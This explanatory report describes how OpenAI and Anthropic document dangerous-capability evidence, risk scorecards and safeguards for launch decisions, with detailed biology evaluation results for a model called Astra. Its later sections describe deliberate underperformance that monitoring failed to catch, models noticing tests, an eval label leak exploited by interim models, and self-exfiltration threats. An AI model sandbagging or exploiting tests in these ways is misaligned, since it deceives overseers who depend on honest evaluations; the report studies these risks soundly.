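# Capability reports, risk scorecards and safeguards reports: how AI developers document risk for launch decisions

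## What these reports are and how they came about

Capability reports, risk scorecards and safeguards reports are documents in which an AI developer records what a new model can do, how dangerous those capabilities are, and what protections are in place. The developer's own risk staff write them, and senior managers read them before deciding whether to release the model. The practice dates from 2023. The two main developers that use these documents, the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, have renamed and rearranged them several times since.

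A launch decision is about whether to release a model to the public or put it to wide use inside the company. Internal use counts because a developer's own systems may give a model opportunities that no customer could offer, such as helping to train the next model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with its own precautions. A developer can also decide against a launch. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up.

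Most of the rules for launch decisions come from a frontier safety framework, the published policy in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and says what it will do when a model has them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies adopted these policies voluntarily, but the policies have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

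The core of such a policy is a promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, certain protections will be in place before launch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) stated it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The promise means little until somebody establishes whether a model has the dangerous capability, and the people who run the tests are mostly not the people who decide. At OpenAI, the results go to an internal committee, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision. The decision-makers can't rerun the experiments themselves, so they need a written account of the evidence, including its weak points, that they can challenge.

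A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability that triggers extra protections once a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology when it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors, enough for them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means help beyond what that person could get with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat falls under Critical. OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that has reached High.

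The nearest equivalent in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires that the model significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and also to deploy it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. In principle, a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Neither threshold includes a number. No single test score can settle what counts as "meaningful" or "significantly", so developers have to use judgment, which is a large part of why a report is needed.

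### The five kinds of document

A capability report gathers test results and other evidence of what a model can do and whether it has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, staff compile a "Capabilities Report" with the scores from a set of automated tests and any observations that should change how readers interpret them. The threshold decision is then based on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were.

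A scorecard is a table that gives a model one risk or capability level per category. It is the shortest of these documents and the easiest to misread, because it leaves out the reasoning behind each level.

The safeguards report addresses whether the protections are enough. OpenAI's version must identify the ways severe harm could come about in the planned deployment and match each one to the protections against it. It must also give evidence on how well those protections work, assess the residual risk that remains after them, and state any notable limitations of the information. The matching matters most, because a list of protections shows little until the author ties each one to a way someone could do harm.

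Anthropic's Risk Report covers the company's models together. It assesses each threat after mitigations, gives an overall assessment of risk, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. OpenAI does not require either of its two reports to include that explanation. Anthropic's current policy does not call for reports named "capability report" or "safeguards report", but it requires the Risk Report to include evidence about both capabilities and protections.

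Most of what the public learns comes from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and protections. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each tracked area and its reasoning for the deployment decision. If the model is beyond its High capability threshold, OpenAI adds information about the safeguards. It may summarize or redact what it publishes. Anthropic acknowledges that its Risk Reports share much of their content with system cards, but it holds them to a higher standard of thoroughness and publishes them on a separate schedule.

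### From the scorecard to the Risk Report

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It set out levels of capability with matching protections, and the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. This introduced the scorecard, which graded models from low to critical in each risk category.

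Anthropic introduced the longer documents, called Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, in the second version of its policy, on 15 October 2024. It expected that putting all the evidence in one place would give decision makers a fuller picture and make it easier to get feedback. Another change in the same version probably mattered as much. The policy had relied on tests specified in advance, but these could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, so staff now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. That meant writing out the premises of their case, whereas one line in a table is enough to record whether a model passed a fixed test.

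In reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques (ways of drawing out the most a model can do), such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This admission is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed those gaps in its internal Capability Report, and it judged the risk of having seriously underestimated the model to be low. This is an early example of how such reports are useful, because others can question that judgment only if the gaps are on record.

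OpenAI adopted the same pair of documents on 15 April 2025. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) renamed the Preparedness Scorecard to Capabilities Reports and added Safeguards Reports. In a footnote to the framework, OpenAI acknowledges that the pair "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP" (Responsible Scaling Policy). OpenAI also explained why safeguards now needed a separate report. Until then, it had relied on its belief that its models, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. It expected that to change soon, and a report on capabilities can't by itself support launching a model that is capable of severe harm.

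Anthropic had a different difficulty. By early 2026 it was finding it hard to show that a model lacked the ability to do AI research, which was the subject of one of its thresholds. In February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but conceded that confident rulings were becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic no longer wanted to rely on the determination alone, so on 10 February it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

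Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a full rewrite that took effect two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, introduced the Risk Report. Anthropic said it made the wider change because developers face a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on all of them and the world may end up less safe if a careful one pauses while careless ones continue. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to the recommendations unilaterally. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold no longer leads automatically to a fixed set of protections. Much more now depends on the written argument about overall risk, and on how honest that argument is.

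### When a report falls due

OpenAI prepares its reports in response to deployments, while Anthropic issues Risk Reports on a schedule. OpenAI's general test is whether a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. The framework gives four examples, listed in the first rows of the table.

| Developer | Event | What falls due | When |
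|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A new frontier model for outside release | Capabilities Report; Safeguards Report if the model crosses a threshold | Before deployment |
| OpenAI | An agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) well beyond earlier systems, even if only staff use it | The same | Before deployment |
| OpenAI | New conditions of use, such as allowing customers to retrain the model or releasing its weights | Fresh reports where the old ones no longer fit | Before the change |
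| OpenAI | A minor update or a smaller copy with an unexpectedly large jump in ability | The same as for a new model | Before deployment |
| Anthropic | None; the calendar decides | Risk Report | Every three to six months |
| Anthropic | Public release of a model significantly more capable than all those it has publicly analysed | Analysis of that model | On release |
| Anthropic | A finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has publicly analysed | Analysis of that model | Within 30 days of the finding |

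(Misalignment, in the last row, means that a model pursues ends its developer did not intend. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it without the developer.)

The strength of OpenAI's arrangement is that the committee should receive the evidence before anyone can deploy a covered model or open an old one to retraining. OpenAI may also choose a version of a model still in development for testing if it foresees severe risk before release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a similar case from August 2026. After a few days of internal tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It paused the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

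This schedule handles slow change badly. Several small updates can add up to a large one even though each looks too small to need a report. In unclear cases, the committee decides whether the framework applies. OpenAI also has no deadline for reassessing a model already in use. It says that one round of testing gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users keep finding better ways to elicit them, and it promises to reassess "as needed". It will also review a safeguard if there is evidence that it is failing, but this depends on someone finding that evidence.

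Reports on a fixed schedule are better than launch reports at catching problems that arise between launches, because staff must look even when nothing has happened. Staff must also review the previous Risk Report and note where practice has departed from what it described. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is the best evidence so far that this exercise finds problems. In it, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded one of its February verdicts, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A report written for a launch might well have missed the filter lapse, because no new model came with it. The August report also covered two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5. Staff were already using the more capable one heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic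 details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

Reporting at intervals delays disclosure. A Risk Report describes the situation on a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic changes its safeguards the day after that date, the report need not mention the change, and the next report may come six months later. About seven months can therefore pass before Anthropic has to explain the change publicly. Anthropic also doesn't need a new Risk Report before it starts using each model. When it begins using a strong new model internally between reports, the next Risk Report has to explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. That explanation is useful for learning, but by then the model has been running for months. The off-cycle analyses are meant to shorten the wait.

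The two off-cycle rules apply to individual models that already exist, so they don't fit a finding about a company's whole trajectory well. One of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for the company to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. On 10 November 2026, three months after its last Risk Report, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the filing with the company's other publications and found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it believed that model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because the determination rested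 on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. Anthropic has said that further reports will follow.

### Changes since July 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's rules took effect on 8 July 2026. It introduced the coverage date, redefined the automated-research threshold and required the company to disclose, at a high level, where it has redacted a public Risk Report. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists 3.4 as the newest version (Anthropic, 2026). The company also plans a separate policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

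OpenAI's position is less settled. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, focused on a recent security incident involving Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) and the early evidence about Astra.

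OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework's detailed examples of safeguards stop at High, and OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity and described stronger safeguards for its release, but it still linked to the April 2025 framework. Because that framework does not spell out what sufficient protection at the Critical level would be, readers of OpenAI's documents on Astra should check which standard the company was applying.

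## Writing the capability report

OpenAI's staff write their Capabilities Reports for an internal committee, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, is detailed enough to show how the company assembles the evidence. Its biology section gives the tests, thresholds and scores, and also covers two tests that OpenAI had decided to drop.

Staff work in roughly the same order for any dangerous capability. They describe how the harm could happen and choose tests that stand in for the capability. They set the scores that would count as a warning, then try to get the model's best performance and correct for the questions it refused to answer. After that, they look for evidence that automated tests can't supply.

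### Starting from the threat model

A threat model describes who could cause the harm, how they would do it and what stops them now. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if staff can identify a plausible way it could lead to severe harm and can build tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

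The threat model for the High threshold in biology involves a novice trying to make a known weapon. OpenAI's hypothesis is that one of the main things holding novices back is laboratory skill, including tacit knowledge (know-how that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down) and troubleshooting (working out why an experiment failed). All four of its tests for High are therefore about lab work that is difficult or has gone wrong. The choice is reasonable, but what the results show about risk depends on the hypothesis. If the main obstacle were getting materials unnoticed, a model could do very well on all four tests and add little to the danger. A capability report should therefore present the hypothesis as a hypothesis, as OpenAI does here, and ideally include what evidence would change it.

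A capability report should also identify the version of the threshold it used, because a verdict on a model under an older version doesn't automatically carry over to a new one. Anthropic, for example, listed an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the policy changes in its August 2026 Risk Report.

### Automated tests and their thresholds

OpenAI divides its capability tests into "scalable evaluations", which are automated, and "deep dives", which are slower investigations meant to check the automated results. It did this because it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. Every covered model goes through the automated tests before deployment, and a deep dive follows when the committee wants more evidence.

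OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each automated test in advance, so that no one can choose the number to suit the result. A model that reaches this score may have reached the capability threshold, but staff still have to judge whether it has. They can conclude that a model scoring above the indicative threshold lacks the dangerous ability, or that one scoring below has it.

The table gives the four High tests that OpenAI ran on Astra. The last column is explained further below.

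| Test | Task | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | Pick every true statement about a lab problem, and no false one | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (108 questions) | Say how to fix a serious error planted in a published lab procedure | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | Choose one of four answers to a question that needs insider or hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
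| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | Find and fix a realistic error in an unpublished lab procedure | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Three of these thresholds come from the 80th percentile of human experts, the score that about four in five of them did not beat. For the virology test, OpenAI used results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks and wrote the questions. SecureBio's 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and the 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31%. The ProtocolQA figure comes from 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The TroubleshootingBench figure comes from only 12 experts, so the 80th percentile is near the third-best score, and one or two unusually strong participants could move the threshold by several points.

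OpenAI calculated the 80% threshold for the tacit-knowledge test by taking the most common expert answer to each question and working out how often that answer was correct. A group's pooled answers will usually beat those of most of its members, so Astra had to do better on this test, relative to a single expert, than on the other three. A report that put all four thresholds in a table without explaining this would mislead its readers.

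### Getting the most out of the model

How reassuring a low score is depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out what a model can do. Under OpenAI's framework, staff try to approximate what the adversary in the threat model could extract, so they should use the model's highest settings and the best available scaffolds (the tools and instructions that help a model work through a task). If OpenAI plans to release the weights, staff should also retrain the model for the dangerous task, because an attacker could do so.

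OpenAI tried several kinds of prompting and scaffolding on Astra but still warned that fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task), longer runs or new ways of using the model could bring out more capability than its tests did. So a capability report needs a separate description of the elicitation. Readers can't judge a score of 41% without knowing how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and how long it could work.

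Readers also need to know which version of the model was tested. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will refuse some test questions too, so its score will partly reflect its willingness to answer. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" or "railfree" version, which lacks the refusal training. OpenAI used one for its tests of Critical ability. Its framework calls for a version that rarely refuses in all capability testing, but the version of Astra used for the High tests refused often, and OpenAI corrected the scores afterwards. Running the helpful-only version on those tests as well would have measured capability more directly.

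Anthropic releases its top models in two configurations with the same weights. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports whether each evaluation used Mythos, which lacks certain safeguards, or Fable, which has them. Anthropic kept the two configurations for version 5.2 in November. Only results from the less protected configuration can show what the underlying model can do, while results with the safeguards on are evidence of whether the safeguards work.

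### Correcting for refusals

The 60-question tacit-knowledge test shows how much the correction can matter. Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63.33%), ten short of the 80% threshold. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a success, along with every "safe completion" that did not fully answer the question. This raised the score to 54 (90.00%), six above the threshold.

Nobody knows how many of the 16 withheld questions Astra could have answered correctly. It got 38 of the 44 questions it did answer right, or 86%, so it needed ten more to reach the 80% threshold. Random guessing among four choices would have added about four, for a total of 42. At its 86% rate, Astra would have got about 14 of the 16. The withheld questions might be harder, since they are presumably more dangerous. Still, Astra would have had to do much worse on them to stay under 80%, so OpenAI was right to treat this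 test as passed.

SecureBio instead leaves out refused questions, which on this test would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. The same answers can therefore be reported as 63%, 86% or 90%, depending on how refusals are counted. A developer's score can't be meaningfully compared with an outside tester's until the reader knows which convention each used. It is safest to print the number of refusals, so that readers can work out all three figures.

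For the other three tests, the correction changes Astra's scores but not whether they are above the threshold, so refusals did not decide those results. Astra was above the threshold on the virology test and TroubleshootingBench even with refusals counted as failures. On ProtocolQA, it was below the threshold even with refusals counted as successes. It scored 49 out of 108 (45.37%) and needed 59.

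OpenAI calls the corrected figure a conservative upper bound, but the correction accounts only for refusals. A model that answers wrongly because staff gave it poor tools also scores below its ability. The method can also create a false impression of progress. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributed the very large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to safety training, with little change in underlying ability.

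Correcting for refusals stops working when the refusal rate is high. SecureBio has a test of whether a model can help someone get around the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), pre-release versions of Astra's generation with ordinary refusal training refused every request in this test. Leaving out refusals then leaves no data, and counting them as successes gives a meaningless 100%, so only a railfree version can produce a score.

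### Deep dives

The automated tests measure whether a model can answer questions about laboratory work. The threat model concerns what a person could do with those answers, which a multiple-choice test does not measure. Deep dives are supposed to provide some of this missing evidence. OpenAI's list includes red-teaming, in which experts try to obtain dangerous help from the model, as well as consultation with specialists, tests by outside organisations and laboratory studies.

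A laboratory uplift study comes closest to reproducing the threat model. Some participants work with the model and others without it, and researchers compare how well each group does at real laboratory tasks. This tests whether beginners can describe a problem well enough to get useful advice and then carry it out themselves. Such studies are slow. For Astra, OpenAI drew on previous uplift studies, red-teaming and outside testing, and said that further studies might change its conclusion. A study of an earlier model is useful evidence, but it can't show how much more help a more capable successor would give.

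Outside testers work under tight deadlines. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the next model in the series, SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The eighteen days between access and the final report are enough to run existing tests on several versions and have virologists question the model by hand, but not to design and run a new laboratory study. OpenAI offered advice on how to elicit the model's best performance, but SecureBio kept control of its methods and checked them against an outside standard.

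The outside results on the first Astra are a good example of why deep dives are worthwhile. Its results on knowledge tests were mixed. Astra had the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two virology tests, just under 58% on each. It roughly matched its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test about human pathogens, and did worse on a test of highly specialised biology, with 61.6% against 67.6%. But Astra did clearly better than Sol on a long task it had to do by itself, which was to reproduce AI models for biology from published papers. A helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, against 69% for Sol. Both versions of Astra that SecureBio tested were also the first models to produce usable protein designs within SecureBio's limits on time and computing power. A report based only on question-and-answer tests would have missed these gains.

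### Why three out of four became High

Astra was above the indicative threshold on three of the four tests when OpenAI counted refusals as successes, and on two using raw scores. OpenAI concluded that it should, as a precaution, treat Astra as High, although there is no rule that three out of four is enough.

The case is weaker than "three out of four" suggests. OpenAI thought that two of the three tests above the line, the tacit-knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench, might be saturated, and it was considering retiring both. Without them, Astra is above the threshold on one test and below it on the other. Two of the results are also hard to reconcile. Astra did worse than the threshold experts on ProtocolQA, which uses published procedures with glaring errors, but better than the experts on TroubleshootingBench, where the procedures are unpublished and the errors can be subtle. Perhaps the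 grading differs, or one group of experts was stronger than the other, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

Precaution justifies the decision despite this gap. If OpenAI wrongly treats a model as High, it keeps unnecessary protections and some legitimate researchers get refusals, whereas wrongly treating a model as below High may mean releasing a dangerous model without adequate protection. OpenAI already had High safeguards in biology, so erring on the side of caution would have done fairly little harm. The same evidence would be a poor basis for stating that Astra definitely gives novices meaningful help. OpenAI's wording is not quite consistent on this point. It writes at the start of its assessment that Astra reaches the High level, but in the detailed biology section that it is treating Astra as High as a precaution. The second description more accurately reflects what the tests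 support.

### Ruling out Critical

A model can reach Critical in biology by helping an expert develop a new threat, or by completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention once it is connected to tools and equipment. OpenAI used four tests of how well a model predicts the results of biological experiments. Three were new and used unpublished data, which a model can't have memorised.

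| Test | What the model predicts | Measure | Indicative threshold | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble | Rank correlation (1 is a perfect ordering) | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein function | How single changes to a human protein affect its activity | Mean R² (1 is perfect prediction) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
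| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | How well coronavirus proteins work with the ACE2 receptors of different mammals | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations will appear next in a virus of bacteria and its host's DNA | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra passed none of them. It came closest on the virus-shell test, where a simple baseline using a freely available protein model scored 0.288. It fell far short on the co-evolution test, which uses negative log-likelihood, a measure of how little probability the model gave to what actually happened. Astra scored 12.58, and the threshold was 9.40. If these figures are averages per mutation in natural logarithms, Astra gave the real mutations roughly one twenty-fourth of the probability that the threshold requires.

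When OpenAI had tested both the ordinary version of a model and the helpful-only version, which has refusals removed, it reported the better result. This was sensible, because removing refusals doesn't guarantee a higher score. On the SHP2 test, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40.

OpenAI concluded from these four results that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical. Ruling out a capability this way requires a further inference, which OpenAI stated explicitly for the SHP2 test. It argued that the task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does poorly on it probably can't do the harder task. The inference is good if anyone designing a new threat would need this kind of prediction. It is weaker if an expert could get the prediction from specialised software and use the model for something else, such as ideas or planning. OpenAI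 named creative ideation as one of the bottlenecks to Critical, but none of the four tests measures that or whether a model could run the whole process by itself.

Anthropic has found it increasingly difficult to judge whether its models cross CB-2, its threshold for capabilities around making novel chemical and biological weapons. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 did not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Including such caveats is more useful to a decision-maker than reporting only that the threshold was not crossed, because the decision-maker then knows that the next model may get a different verdict.

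### How the evidence goes wrong

Saturation is the easiest fault to spot. A test is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between strong models, often because they all score close to the maximum. Astra's result on the tacit-knowledge set was similar to those of past models, so it showed that Astra was still above the threshold but not whether it was more dangerous than its predecessors. A threshold can also become too easy long before models reach a test's maximum score. Astra's raw score on the virology test was nearly twice the 80th-percentile expert's, and the committee would learn almost nothing new from another model scoring above 31%. Replacing tests takes time. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life-sciences model, still included TroubleshootingBench eight weeks after OpenAI said it was considering retiring the test.

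High scores can come from leaks. In one of the tests that OpenAI retired, the model had to say which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one did. Some interim versions of the model inferred that there was only one from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts of the runs, and it would not have been visible in the scores. Similarly, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test built from known flaws in a browser component, but in one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used another published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new set of problems from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

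Weak elicitation is harder to see, because it looks like a lack of ability. One warning sign is a score that makes little sense next to the model's other results. Astra and a helpful-only version of it both scored 0.0% on the protein-binding test, although GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. If a single correct choice counts as a success, picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time. A zero therefore suggests that the models were giving some other kind of answer, such as naming no protein or several, or that something in the set-up had failed. OpenAI was retiring the test anyway, but when a test matters, staff should check the transcripts before reporting a result like this as evidence of low ability. Ordinary-looking scores can also result from weak elicitation. Anthropic discovered that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic elicitation techniques.

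A different weakness of the human baselines is that the High threshold is about novices, while the indicative thresholds come from experts answering written questions. Presumably the reasoning is that a novice doesn't need an expert if the model can troubleshoot like a good one. But the written questions clearly describe what went wrong, and a novice may not know which details matter, so the scores could overstate how much the model would help. They could also understate it, because a model that scores below the experts could still be very useful to someone who knows almost nothing. Only an uplift study with real novices could reveal either error.

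Choosing thresholds late is a problem because the people choosing them may already know roughly how the model performs. OpenAI said that setting thresholds for its three new Critical tests was difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, called the numbers preliminary and expected to change them. It did not say when it settled each number, so readers can't check whether it did so before the first scores came in. Including a date with each threshold would fix this with almost no effort. If staff later change a threshold, the report should show the result under both the old and new thresholds.

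A proxy test measures something that resembles the dangerous ability, sometimes only loosely. OpenAI retired a DNA-design test partly because another AI system judged the designs, so a model could have raised its score by learning to exploit that system's mistakes, without producing DNA that worked any better in a cell. The newer tests use real laboratory measurements, but the viruses in the co-evolution test infect bacteria, and the coronavirus experiment used existing proteins with no new mutations. These are sensible safety choices, but they also make the tests very different from the threat.

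OpenAI has begun to fill some of these gaps. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests for High and Critical from "additional informational assessments". This seems a good way to report a test before anyone knows what score should cause concern. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) picks out the new methods. In one exploratory test, Bio-Probe, the model has to predict whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis. In another, EUREKA-Bench, it has to invent methods for computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty.

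Two of the additions cover what the September tests left out. The research company Sequitur measured how much of a multi-week laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself in simulation, using harmless organisms. OpenAI has no indicative threshold for that test yet. OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a railfree version would come up with dangerous ideas in response to minimal prompts. They reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. The judgment of two people, with the details necessarily secret, is weak evidence on such an important question, but it addresses the question, which the prediction tests didn't.

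All of these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, the company's monitoring could not reliably detect this. This doesn't show that Astra held back on any biology test, but it makes low scores weaker evidence than high ones, because a model can deliberately answer a question wrong but can't fake knowledge it lacks. Deliberate underperformance is therefore unlikely to undermine the finding that Astra is High, but it could undermine the finding that Astra is not Critical. Correcting for refusals doesn't help, because a deliberate mistake looks the same as an honest one.

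Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raised deliberate underperformance as a possible concern with the newer model too. He noted that its results on the High biology tests were slightly lower than before, and that OpenAI had seen more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. A more ordinary explanation for the lower results is that the model's abilities are uneven, since SecureBio also found mixed results, with gains on its virology tests and losses in molecular biology and specialised knowledge. In its framework, OpenAI planned to respond to deliberate underperformance either with elicitation strong enough to overcome it or with a cautious upper bound taken from results where the model wasn't holding back. Both remedies require staff to tell when a model is really trying, which they could not do reliably with Astra.

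## Turning the evidence into a risk level

Launch rules refer to risk levels, so after testing someone has to assign a level based on the evidence. OpenAI's first method was its December 2023 scorecard. OpenAI no longer uses it, but most later arguments about risk levels are about strengths or weaknesses it had.

### The 2023 scorecard

OpenAI rated models in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (how far a model can act and keep itself running without people), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The sample scorecard had a fifth row for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks nobody had identified yet. Each of the four categories had written definitions of Low, Medium, High and Critical. In persuasion, a Low model was about as convincing as a low-quality article, and a High one matched "a country-wide change agent". OpenAI called its estimates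 of the Medium level and above speculative.

Each category got two ratings. For the first, staff tested the model without protections and tried to create the worst known case, for example by fine-tuning it for the misuse in question. For the second, they ran the same tests on a version with protections. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after protections was Medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was High or lower. The rating before protections determined how well the company had to guard the model against theft.

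Staff used "indicators" to link test scores to risk levels. When a score met or approached an indicator's threshold, the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal review committee, analysed the data further and set the level. The model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, so a model rated Low in three categories and Medium in one was rated Medium overall.

The table shows how this worked for o1, a reasoning model whose ratings OpenAI (2024) published in December 2024. These ratings describe a model far weaker than current ones.

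| Category | What Medium meant | What Critical meant (shortened) | o1 before protections | o1 after protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software unaided, or runs new kinds of attack given only a goal | Low | Low |
| CBRN | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone create a known one | Medium | Medium |
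| Persuasion | As convincing as typical human writing, such as an op-ed | Can get almost anyone to act against their own interest | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Chains varied actions together and acquires resources, such as a rented server | Survives and copies itself in the wild, steals its own weights, or does AI research unaided | Low | Low |
| Overall | | | Medium | Medium |

The last two columns are identical because the committee gave o1 no credit for its protections, "to err on the side of caution". That was prudent, but the second rating therefore added no information. The method was also limited because repeating the tests on a protected model shows whether it refuses, but can't show the effect of suspending abusive accounts or selling only to trusted customers.

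The rule for the overall rating was cautious too, and it could give very different models the same rating. GPT-4o, an earlier model, was also rated Medium overall. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, its articles and chatbots were no more persuasive than professional human writing on the whole, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. That put GPT-4o just above the threshold for Medium in persuasion, and it was rated Low in every other category. One of o1's Medium ratings was for being able to help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which is more worrying.

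### Why OpenAI dropped Low and Medium

OpenAI's April 2025 framework kept only the High and Critical levels and defined them by capability. Under this framework, OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards are sufficient, and documents them in their own report. OpenAI described the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

The practical argument for dropping the two lower levels, Low and Medium, is that neither stopped a launch. *GPT-4o System Card*, a critical commentary with the same title as OpenAI's document, had already said that the Medium thresholds "don't matter at all". Mowshowitz disagrees with the argument but summarizes it in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*: every model is at least Low, any decent model would by then be at least Medium, and everybody had accepted the release of Medium models.

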